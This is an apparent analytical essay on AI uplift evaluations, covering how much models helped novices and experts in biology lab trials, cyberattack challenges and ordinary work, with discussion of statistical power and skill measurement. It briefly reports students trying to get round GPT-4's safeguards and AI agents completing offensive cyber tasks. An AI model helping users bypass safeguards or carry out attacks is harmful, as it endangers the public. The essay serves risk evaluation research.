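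Overall, access to models multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by about 1.8. The ratio of odds ratios is the factor by which that figure changes when a characteristic rises by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means people with more of the characteristic gained less from access.

Participants reported their biology experience on a 30-point scale. The average was about 4.7 and the standard deviation was about the same, so one standard deviation below average is a score of 0, and one above is a score of about 9. If everyone's unaided success rate were 55%, the estimate for experience and the two ends of its confidence interval would imply these changes in success rates:

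| Ratio of odds ratios | Change for someone who scored 0 | Change for someone who scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 (lower end) | +31 points | −12 points |
| 0.68 (estimate) | +21 points | +5 points |
| 1.36 (upper end) | +7 points | +20 points |

The estimate suggests that complete beginners gained more. But the data are also consistent with the AI making the more experienced participants perform worse, or with it helping them about three times as much as it helped the beginners.

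The width of this interval also implies that the trial had 80% power to detect a difference only if each additional standard deviation of experience multiplied or divided the odds ratio by about 2.7. For a difference that large, a model would have had to multiply a complete beginner's odds of success by nearly 5 while reducing the odds of someone who scored 9. Few people would expect the effect to differ that much among novices.

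### A narrow range of skill

A much larger trial with the same eligibility rules would still have compared novices with other novices. Among the participants, 84% scored 10 or less on the 30-point scale, and none had a doctorate. About half of the average score came from experience with pipettes. The average score for growing cells, the skill most relevant to the subgroup tests, was below 1 out of 6.

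The fitted trend is too uncertain to extend to experts. For someone who scored 30, the confidence interval for the experience term alone runs from a model dividing the odds of success by about 200 to a model multiplying them by about 9. Even that range assumes that the trend among beginners continues unchanged through years of training.

Recruiting experts would address the problem, and some readers of the trial think experts are the better group to study. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* suggested that randomising about 100 experts would probably be enough, even if their abilities varied widely. If half of them would succeed unaided, a trial of that size could detect an average uplift of about 28 percentage points. It could show how uplift varied among the experts only if the variation was enormous.

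### Fewer successes than planned

Hong and colleagues chose their sample size by simulating the three core tasks. They expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the treatment arm to complete all three, and calculated that about 75 people per arm would give 90% power to detect that difference. The actual rates were far lower, mainly because of two tasks:

| Core task | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
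|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The plan also wrongly assumed that models would help most with assembling DNA, where the treatment arm did slightly worse, and least with growing cells, where the observed gain was largest.

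Outside forecasters made similar mistakes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% for the control arm and 27% for the treatment arm. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave 8% and 16%.

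Hong and colleagues calculated the trial's power for its main outcome using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%. The trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. If a model had nearly doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would therefore have failed to detect the effect almost two times in three. An interaction with skill would have been much harder to detect, for the reasons given in the previous section.

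A smaller weakness was that the organisers stratified the randomisation by morning or afternoon session, so that each arm would have enough laboratory space, and not by skill. Stratifying by skill would have gained little, though, because the arms were well matched on biology experience anyway, with average scores of 4.4 and 5.0.

The timing of the measurements is a bigger problem, because participants filled in the "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after they had already worked in the laboratory with or without a model. Several days of practice, or of reading a model's confident explanations, might change how people describe their past experience. The effect is probably small, but surveying participants before assigning them to groups would have ruled it out.

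### One significant result and one that just misses

The estimated effect of nonverbal reasoning on success at growing cells was similar in both arms. Each additional standard deviation in reasoning score multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the control arm (p = 0.020) and by 1.84 in the treatment arm (p = 0.075). Only the control result is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that reasoning ability matters only without a model, or that AI puts people of different abilities on an equal footing.

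The odds ratios are almost the same, at 1.84 in the treatment arm and 1.95 in the control arm. Dividing the first by the second gives the 0.94 in the first table, which has a p-value of 0.90. The treatment arm's estimate is not statistically significant, mostly because it is less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 to 3.62, compared with 1.11 to 3.44 in the control arm.

Across both arms, people with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.91, p = 0.003). The trial gives no evidence that these scores also predicted who would gain from a model, but it does not rule out a large difference in gain between high and low scorers, in either direction.

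The organisers gave this test at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 novices took it. Using a chatbot for eight weeks probably doesn't change anyone's score on abstract puzzles. But the results leave out most of the people who quit, whom the main analysis counts as failures. This would bias the results if the models affected who stayed in the study.

### Why model usage is not a subgroup

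Usage within the treatment arm ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation of usage, interval 0.71 to 2.73). The number of images people uploaded to the models did not predict success either.

The control arm had no usage to record, so these results do not show how much the heavy users gained. The researchers also reported no interaction test for usage.

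A flat relationship between usage and success could hide a large benefit. If struggling participants ask more questions and the answers help them catch up, heavy and light users would succeed equally often, even though the heavy users gained a great deal. Hong and colleagues cite the flat result as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, but participants chose how much to use the AI. To test the effect of usage, researchers would have to assign it at random, for example by capping the number of questions some participants could ask.

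The test of YouTube searches has a related flaw. Both arms could use YouTube, so an interaction can at least be calculated (P = 0.38). But participants made these searches after assignment, and access to a model may have changed how many they made. The treatment arm ran fewer internet searches overall.

### Wrong advice at the computer

Many people took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain at the bench and cannot easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, complicates this view. The researchers studied participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where participants went wrong.

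They concentrated on assembling DNA, the task where the planners had expected models to help most. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way of joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original data suggested that this step was easy, since 56 of the 60 people in the treatment arm who requested materials asked for the correct ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which pointed to poor bench skills as the main obstacle.

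But many of those 56 people had requested several pieces, with the correct ones among them. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces participants used in their final attempt, the picture changed:

| Outcome for the treatment arm | People |
|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Made the right choices but failed at the bench | 17 |
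| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 41%, not the 21% that the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate because nobody can know whether the other 31 would have made another mistake. People who chose correctly may also have been generally more careful or able.

The models frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversations. Part of the low uplift therefore came from errors that a better model could avoid, rather than from a fixed limit on what a beginner can learn from text. Incorrect advice may not account for all 31 wrong choices, because some participants may have misread or ignored good advice.

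### Carrying the estimate over to later models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made, and they handle poorly written prompts much better. The 1.4-fold estimate and its upper limit of 2.62 therefore apply to models that were already well out of date when this analysis appeared, and the uplift a later model gives the same people could exceed both figures.

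As a rough calculation, suppose that better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to make the right choices, and that 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench. About 25 of the 77 people in the treatment arm (32%) would have assembled the DNA correctly, compared with 18% of the control arm. On this optimistic assumption, the treatment arm would have gone from slightly behind the control arm to about 14 percentage points ahead, without any improvement in manual skill.

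Better models could also change how uplift varies with skill. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better than novices at catching a model's mistakes and asking sharper questions. If so, some of the experts' advantage should disappear as models make fewer mistakes. Even if a 2025 trial had measured perfectly how uplift varies with skill, its results might not hold for a 2026 model.

Finding out how much more people would achieve requires another trial, because new evidence on advice alone cannot settle it. Trials are slow, and Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each new model still predict what people can do. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than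 a year, although he expects later ones to be faster. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at novel work is harder to define.

Active Site has committed to repeating its study and thinks the method could be extended to other skill levels, such as PhD students. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of projects for fellows on the MATS research programme, mentions "a new 2026 novice uplift study" but gives no results. The organisers expect the study to produce chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and measures of performance on each task. They want to combine these with the earlier data to predict how participants would have done with a different AI model, then check the predictions against real outcomes that the modellers have not seen. Since the new study also recruits novices, it should provide more evidence about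 how uplift changes between models than about how it changes with expertise.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the trial, rising to 11% by 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many participants had failed before reaching the bench, so the figures may well be too low.

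## Whether novices or experts gain more

The 2025 laboratory trial recruited beginners, so it could not show whether experts gain more from a model than novices do. A few other studies have included people at more than one skill level, but their results conflict. Experts appeared to gain more in a 2024 trial on biological threats, while novices appeared to gain more in two later cyber studies. All three studies were small, so chance could explain much of the conflict. But novices and experts also benefit from a model for different reasons, and how much each reason matters depends on the task.

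### Why either group might gain more

The argument that novices gain more has four premises, and each can fail:

- Success depends mainly on knowledge that a model has. This is more plausible for a well-documented procedure than for a problem nobody has solved.
- Experts already have this knowledge and novices don't. As models improve, experts have more to learn from them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory problems.
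- A novice can get the knowledge more easily from a model than from a search engine. OpenAI, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), reported that dangerous biological information was easier to find online than it had expected, which leaves a model less to add.
- A novice who has the knowledge can act on it. This often fails in biology, where, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill, not knowledge.

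The opposing argument is that experts ask better questions, notice more of the model's mistakes and can carry out its advice. OpenAI read a sample of participants' conversations and found that experts asked more detailed questions than students did, which gives some support to the first claim. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 cope better with poorly written prompts and make fewer consequential mistakes, so an expert's judgement may now add less.

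Experts' advantage in carrying out advice should last longer in laboratory work than in computer work. A chatbot can't do physical tasks such as pipetting for a beginner, but an AI agent can do much of the practical work of a cyberattack because it runs commands itself instead of only suggesting them.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how agents could make specialised biological AI tools accessible to novices and help experts generate and test far more designs. An evaluator might then find that novices gain more when counting the people able to complete a known design, but that experts gain more when counting new designs.

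Uplift could also be greatest for people with intermediate skill, such as students or technicians. A complete beginner may be unable to act on a model's advice, and a specialist may not need it.

A short calculation shows when each pattern would appear. Suppose a person needs a workable plan, which they have with probability k, and must then carry it out, which they manage with probability e. Without a model, their chance of success is k × e. If the model raises k to k′ and leaves e unchanged, then

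uplift = (k′ − k) × e

Experts usually have less room to improve their plans, which makes k′ − k smaller, but they are better at carrying plans out, which makes e larger. In this invented example, the model gives everyone an equally good plan:

| Task (illustration) | Beginner | Student | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known task at a computer | (95% − 10%) × 90% = 77 points | (95% − 40%) × 90% = 50 points | (95% − 90%) × 90% = 5 points |
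| Known task at a bench | (95% − 10%) × 10% = 9 points | (95% − 40%) × 50% = 28 points | (95% − 90%) × 90% = 5 points |
| New problem at a bench | (50% − 0%) × 10% = 5 points | (50% − 5%) × 50% = 23 points | (50% − 20%) × 90% = 27 points |

Beginners gain most on the known computer task, students on the known bench task, and specialists on the new problem. Beginners' uplift would be lower in every row if they got worse plans than everyone else because they asked vaguer questions or missed the model's mistakes. The calculation also leaves out help with execution. An agent can provide this, and a chatbot sometimes can by talking someone through a procedure.

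### Experts and students in OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 is one of the few on biological misuse to estimate uplift separately for two skill levels, though the model dates from 2023 and is now long out of date. The trial recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each participant had up to five hours for five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. An outside specialist scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

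| Gain from GPT-4, in points | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple tests, although OpenAI notes that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only one tested.

The experts' gain in accuracy was 0.63 points larger than the students'. With 25 people in each arm of each group, this gap would be statistically significant only if the standard deviation of people's average scores within an arm was below about 0.8 points. The true spread could easily be larger on a ten-point scale. If it were 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 1.8, so the true gain might be larger for students.

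The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent some time trying to get round its safeguards. An automated search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

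Other differences may have worked against the experts. About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups. The trial is therefore weak evidence that experts gain more, but it is a reason not to assume they gain nothing.

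On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 scored about as well as experts without it. This suggests how far a model can close the performance gap, but not which group gains more.

### Novices with models against experts without them

In a later study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, testing novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Access to 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an odds ratio of 4.16.

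Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which the study had expert results. But the experts worked without models, so the study estimates no uplift for them. It compares the novices' Y(1) with the experts' Y(0), and a comparison of uplift also needs the experts' Y(1). Two of the tests show how much depends on that missing number:

| Test | Novices without models | Novices with models | Experts without models | Score experts would need with models to gain as much |
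|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 61.9% |

On the virology test, experts would have gained less than the novices if they had scored 35% with a model, and more if they had scored 55%. The novices' odds ratio can't establish which group would gain more. Applying it to the experts' baseline of 22.2% predicts a score of about 54% and a larger gain than the novices', but this assumes that a model multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount.

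The time limits also favoured the novices. They had up to an hour and a half for each question on these tests, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. On the human pathogen test, the scores of novices with models rose during the session, so some of their lead over the experts may have come from the extra time.

The study included two groups of novices, but it can't show which of them gained more either. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer problems, typically one each, either with or without models.

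Uplift for this technical group varied widely between tasks. On one coding task, models raised the average score from 17% to 78%. On another, everyone scored zero with or without them. On a long virology problem, people with models scored slightly lower (53% against 58%), perhaps because everyone had received the most important research paper at the start. Because the tasks differed so much, comparing this group with the ten people who answered the questions would reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between the people.

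Developers' evaluations also tend to leave out experts. Gupta and colleagues note that companies' safety frameworks focus mostly on whether a model helps non-experts, which gives evaluators a reason to recruit only non-experts. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran trials with novices when it evaluated Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. These trials can inform a decision about a threshold for novices, but a developer that relies on them could miss a model that mostly helps trained people.

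### Novices and technical users in cyberattacks

The cyber trial by RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute compared people at different skill levels on the same tasks. Its 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a successful attack, between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants had access to 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest chain, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds.

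RAND calls this limited evidence of higher uplift among novices because its estimates were generally not statistically significant. If, for example, the two groups were the same size and a third of the participants completed the chain, the 13-point difference in uplift would have a standard error of about 15 points.

Novices gained most on the early questions in the chain, which fits the argument that models supply missing knowledge. RAND thinks the models gave them some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed with or without a model, so those results can't show which group would gain more from a better model.

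RAND also found that novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times faster with a model, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither result was statistically significant. The models may also have changed who finished, so the finishers with and without a model may not be comparable.

#### When an agent does the work

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, running models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and intervened only to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

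If anyone who can install an agent can complete a task, the chance of success with AI, Y(1), is close to 1 at every skill level. Uplift is then about 1 minus the user's chance of succeeding unaided, so it is larger for people who are worse at the task. On RAND's harder challenges, where novices and technical users both nearly always failed unaided, both groups would gain almost equally.

This study tested agents without novice participants, and some beginners may struggle to install the software. It also covered only systems that nobody was defending. Still, it shows how quickly an estimate of uplift by skill level can go out of date. RAND's technical participants gained little from the chatbots of 2025, but on the harder challenges they might have gained nearly 100 percentage points from an agent a few months later.

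#### Understanding unfamiliar software

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Security researchers do this to analyse malicious software, and attackers can do it to find weaknesses. Each of the 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two programs, one with a model and one without, in random order. The models dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

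The researchers scored participants' explanations out of 8 and divided by the time they took. Novices' rate rose by 98% with a model, from about 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (p = 0.03). Experts' rate rose only slightly, and not significantly. The paper concludes that models narrow the gap in expertise, but a significant result for novices and a non-significant one for experts do not show that novices gained more. The size of the novices' gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives their unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the increase much smaller.

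The study suggests one reason novices might gain more. Models correctly named 85% of the functions that carried out standard, well-documented algorithms, compared with 66% for people. On other functions, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%. A novice who doesn't recognise a standard algorithm can learn what it is from the model, while an expert is more likely to know already. The model was less useful to both groups on unfamiliar code. Some experts also lost time to false claims about vulnerabilities.

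#### Experienced penetration testers

Experienced people can still gain a great deal from a newer agent. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people who had already done penetration testing, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired people with similar experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone then had eight hours to attack the same test network.

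Participants with the agent averaged 66 points, compared with 27 for those without it, and did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the best score, 158, came from someone working without a model. The trial was too small to show how uplift changed with experience, since each arm had only three people in the most experienced category and one in the least.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent on its own. It scored 76, higher than the average for participants who used it, but it never got from the public-facing part of the network into the internal part. Thirteen of the 20 participants with the agent got in, compared with three of the 20 without it.

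These results suggest that the choice of outcome could determine who appears to gain more. Suppose a complete beginner would achieve nothing unaided and, with the agent, would do exactly as well as it did alone:

| Outcome | Beginner (assumed) | Experienced testers (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 to 76 | 27 to 66 |
| Reached the internal network | 0% to 0% | 15% to 65% |

The beginner gains almost twice as many points as the experienced testers, but only the testers become more likely to get inside. For an organisation worried about the theft of its internal data, access matters more than the score. However, the beginner's 0% comes from a single run of the agent, and a second run might have got in.

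#### A hacking contest with conflicting reports

The cyber training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a three-day hacking contest. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. But TechIntelPro, covering the same contest, reported that AI helped lower-ranked teams close the gap in competence.

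The contest is poor evidence for either view, despite its size. The split of 120 to 958 suggests that teams decided for themselves whether to use AI, and those that did may have differed from the others in ability or effort. Grouping teams by their rank in the contest would add another problem, because using AI could have changed their rank.

### Evidence from ordinary work

Studies of ordinary jobs can be large enough to estimate how gains vary with skill. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies using an early GPT-3-family model. With it, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers.

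The assistant was trained on the company's own conversations, including those of its best agents, so beginners could learn those agents' methods from it, while the best agents had little to learn. The study compared agents who got the assistant at different times and did not randomise individuals, but its results support the argument that novices gain more when a model supplies knowledge that experts already have.

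Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), a randomised trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, compared with 17% for those who had scored above average. Relative gains look larger for people who start lower, but the weaker consultants probably gained more in points too, since the stronger group would have needed a starting score about 2.5 times as high to gain the same number of points. On another task, chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

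A trial with small-business owners found the opposite pattern. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4-based business adviser through WhatsApp. On average, it had no detectable effect on business performance. Performance rose by about 15% among those whose businesses had been doing well beforehand and fell by about 8% among those who had been struggling.

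Unlike a support agent, who could often send the suggested reply, an entrepreneur had to decide which advice suited the business and then act on it. Doing this well may take the same judgement that makes a business successful. But the struggling businesses may also have had less money to act on good advice, so the result doesn't show that judgement alone explains the gap.

AI can also slow experts down. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks in projects they knew well when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The trial is weak evidence about how uplift varies with skill today, because it included no novices and coding agents have become much better since then.

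The size of these effects should not carry over to misuse. Everyone in a support centre can already do the job to some extent, while many novices fail at a hard misuse task with or without help. A small improvement lets a support agent resolve a few more problems, but an attacker who gets a little further may still fail completely. Attackers would rarely have an assistant trained on the work of the best people in their field, and a commercial model might refuse to help them.

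The reasons for the different patterns are more likely to carry over. Weaker performers gained most when people could use the model's output almost unchanged, while stronger performers gained most when people had to choose among suggestions and act on them in a complicated setting. A novice attacker using an AI agent that runs its own commands is more like the support agent, and a novice using a chatbot at a laboratory bench is more like the entrepreneur.

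### Which tasks favour which users

The evidence suggests that novices gain more than experts from AI on known tasks at a computer. The misuse studies are too small to establish this alone, but those by RAND and by Basque and colleagues found results in the same direction as much larger studies of support agents and consultants. AI agents strengthen the case, because once they can complete a task alone, less skilled people have more to gain. The main evidence against this is OpenAI's trial, but it gave its experts a less restricted model. This conclusion applies when gains are measured as differences in success rates, and experts can gain more on other scales.

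It is less clear whether novices or experts gain more in long, open-ended attacks. Experienced testers gained a lot in the trial by Yu and colleagues, but nobody gave beginners the same agent and network. If agents still need human direction to get deep into a network, skilled attackers would gain more of the access that matters most. That advantage would shrink as agents learn to get that deep without direction.

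No trial described here measured how much AI helps experts with hands-on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest benefit, which fits the argument that beginners struggle to act on advice. If that argument is right, people with some practical training could gain more than complete beginners on established procedures, and specialists could gain most on new problems. Both predictions are plausible, but neither has direct experimental support.

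A trial needs at least three skill levels to show whether people of intermediate skill gain the most, but the misuse trials that separate their results by skill compare only two. Professional hackers would have been a useful third group in RAND's trial. They might well have completed the easiest chain without a model, so a model would have helped them little there, but they might have been the only people able to benefit from a 2025 chatbot on the harder chains.

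## Reporting uplift as a curve across user skill

Sorting people into novices and experts hides how uplift varies at the skill levels in between. Researchers who measure each participant's skill on a scale can instead plot the chance of success against skill, fitting one curve to people with the model and another to people without it. The gap between the curves at each skill level s is the conditional average treatment effect, τ(s). The uplift curve is this gap plotted on its own, usually in a panel underneath.

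Suppose that the log-odds of success are −4 + s without the model and −3 + s with it, for skill between 0 and 8:

| Skill, s (illustration) | Without the model | With the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |

Uplift peaks at 24.5 points, at a skill of 3.5. A trial that tested only novices at 0 and experts at 8 would report gains of about 3 points and 1 point, and readers would conclude that the model makes little difference. They would miss the people in the middle, whose chance of success rises from one in two to nearly three in four.

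The bars also depend on who counts as a novice. If one trial recruits novices at 0 and another at 2, the second will report five times as much uplift from the same model. Labels such as "expert" cover a wide range too. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an invented example of good reporting with 15 experts whose professional experience runs from 4 to 28 years, and a bar chart would put them all in one bar.

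A single ratio hides even more, since the uplift ratio proposed by Vaccaro and colleagues would be 2.6 for people at 0, 1.5 at 4 and 1.01 at 8. They also suggest using past trials to predict a new model's ratio from its benchmark scores, so that evaluators don't have to run a trial for every release. Such a forecast would apply only to users with the same mix of skill as the participants in those trials.

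### The skill a model is worth

The table gives the vertical gap between the curves. The horizontal gap is the extra skill a person would need in order to do as well without the model as she does with it. If p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, the horizontal gap g is the number that satisfies

p₁(s) = p₀(s + g)

In the illustration, −3 + s equals −4 + (s + 1), so g is 1 at every level of skill. The model helps everyone as much as one extra unit of skill would, although it raises one person's chance of success by 23 percentage points and another's by 1.

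The horizontal gap can also vary with skill. If the log-odds with the model were −2 + 0.5s, g would be 2 − 0.5s. The model would then raise a complete beginner (s = 0) to the unaided level of someone at 2, make no difference to someone at 4, and lower someone at 8 to the unaided level of someone at 6.

The vertical gap is the risk difference at each skill level, so forecasts of successful attacks should use it. The horizontal gap is more useful for deciding whether a model can substitute for a trained person, which is how some developers word their risk thresholds.

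One example is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model. The company's threshold for novel biological weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" skilled attackers. Anthropic conceded that many models already met a literal reading of this threshold by making people more productive, which was not the danger it had in mind. By September, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was asking about the horizontal gap, namely whether the model could substitute for the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

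So far, developers have mostly answered such questions by asking experts for their opinions. Experts who tested Mythos Preview graded its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 is comparable to a junior specialist with one or two years of experience and 4 to a world-leading expert. The median grade was 2, meaning that the help saves an expert meaningful time.

Uplift can also be plotted against time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November system card, in which graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Participants had 16 hours to do the work. Here too the figure comes from judgement, since nobody did the work without the model.

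The vertical gap depends only on the units of success, and the horizontal gap only on the units of skill. Relabelling the skill scale moves people along it but leaves each person's vertical gap unchanged. Switching from success rates to odds changes the vertical gap but not the horizontal one, so the horizontal gap avoids the dispute over differences and ratios, though it is only as meaningful as the units of skill.

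It also needs more data. A trial can show that a model is worth five units of skill to a beginner only if it includes people five units more skilled who work without the model. If the model lifts a beginner above every unaided participant, researchers can conclude only that it is worth more than the range they tested. Where the unaided curve is nearly flat, a small error in a success rate causes a large error in g.

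Thresholds that refer to expertise should also specify what tools the expert has. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* observes that many of them refer to expert-level work without making clear whether the human expert has AI. The horizontal gap, as defined here, compares a user who has the model with a more skilled person who does not.

### Measuring skill

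Years of experience are the easiest measure of skill to collect and explain, since a minister can understand "worth two years in a laboratory". But people learn at different rates, and they usually learn more in their second year than in their twentieth. The measure also fails to distinguish between beginners. In the Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, none of the ten participants had worked in a laboratory before, so all of them would score zero despite their differences in aptitude.

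A written pre-test can separate them, though it measures knowledge better than it measures the ability to carry out a procedure. A work sample, in which people attempt a short practical task without AI, measures that ability more directly. But it is slower and more expensive to run, and the result of one short task may depend heavily on luck.

The format of a test can hide differences in skill. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. When they had to find every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Similarly, an easy pre-test could make a competent technician and a leading specialist look equally skilled.

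Raw marks are also uneven units. On a test of 20 equally hard questions, going from 10 marks to 11 raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.2, while going from 18 to 19 raises them by 0.75. A model that adds one mark therefore gives nearly four times as much uplift in log-odds to a user near the top of the scale as to a user in the middle.

Item response models deal with this by estimating people's skill and questions' difficulty on the same scale. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

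log-odds of a correct answer = skill − difficulty

In the worked illustration, the task has a difficulty of 4 without the model and 3 with it. On this scale, making the task one unit easier is the same as making the user one unit more skilled.

An item response model also lets novices and specialists answer different questions, if the two sets share enough questions to link them. It gives a margin of error for each person's skill as well. But it assumes that all the questions measure one ability. That assumption would be wrong for a test that mixed theory with bench work if some people were good at only one of them. Estimating the difficulty of each question also takes many more test-takers than a typical uplift trial has, so researchers would need to calibrate the test on other people first.

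### How measurement error flattens the curve

No test measures skill exactly. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences in skill. If the reliability is 0.6, the other 40% of the variation comes from lucky guesses, tiredness and which questions were asked. Researchers can estimate reliability by giving the same people two equivalent versions of a test and calculating the correlation between the scores.

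People with very high scores were, on average, partly lucky, and people with very low scores were partly unlucky. If errors are unrelated to skill and both follow a bell curve, then among people with a score of x,

average true skill = m + 0.6(x − m)

where m is the average score. Now suppose that true uplift follows a straight line, a + d × skill. Putting the first equation into the second gives

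average uplift at score x = a + d[m + 0.6(x − m)]

The slope of uplift against the score is 0.6d, where d is the true slope against skill. If each additional unit of skill adds 2 points of uplift, the measured slope will be 1.2 points per mark, however many people take part. The average uplift across all participants is unaffected.

Measurement error has the opposite effect on the horizontal gap, making it look larger. It also flattens the curve for people without the model, so reaching a given success rate takes a larger increase in score. If the curves are straight lines and the test's reliability is 0.6, a model worth 3 marks appears to be worth 5. An unreliable test therefore overstates both how even uplift is across users and how well the model replaces skill.

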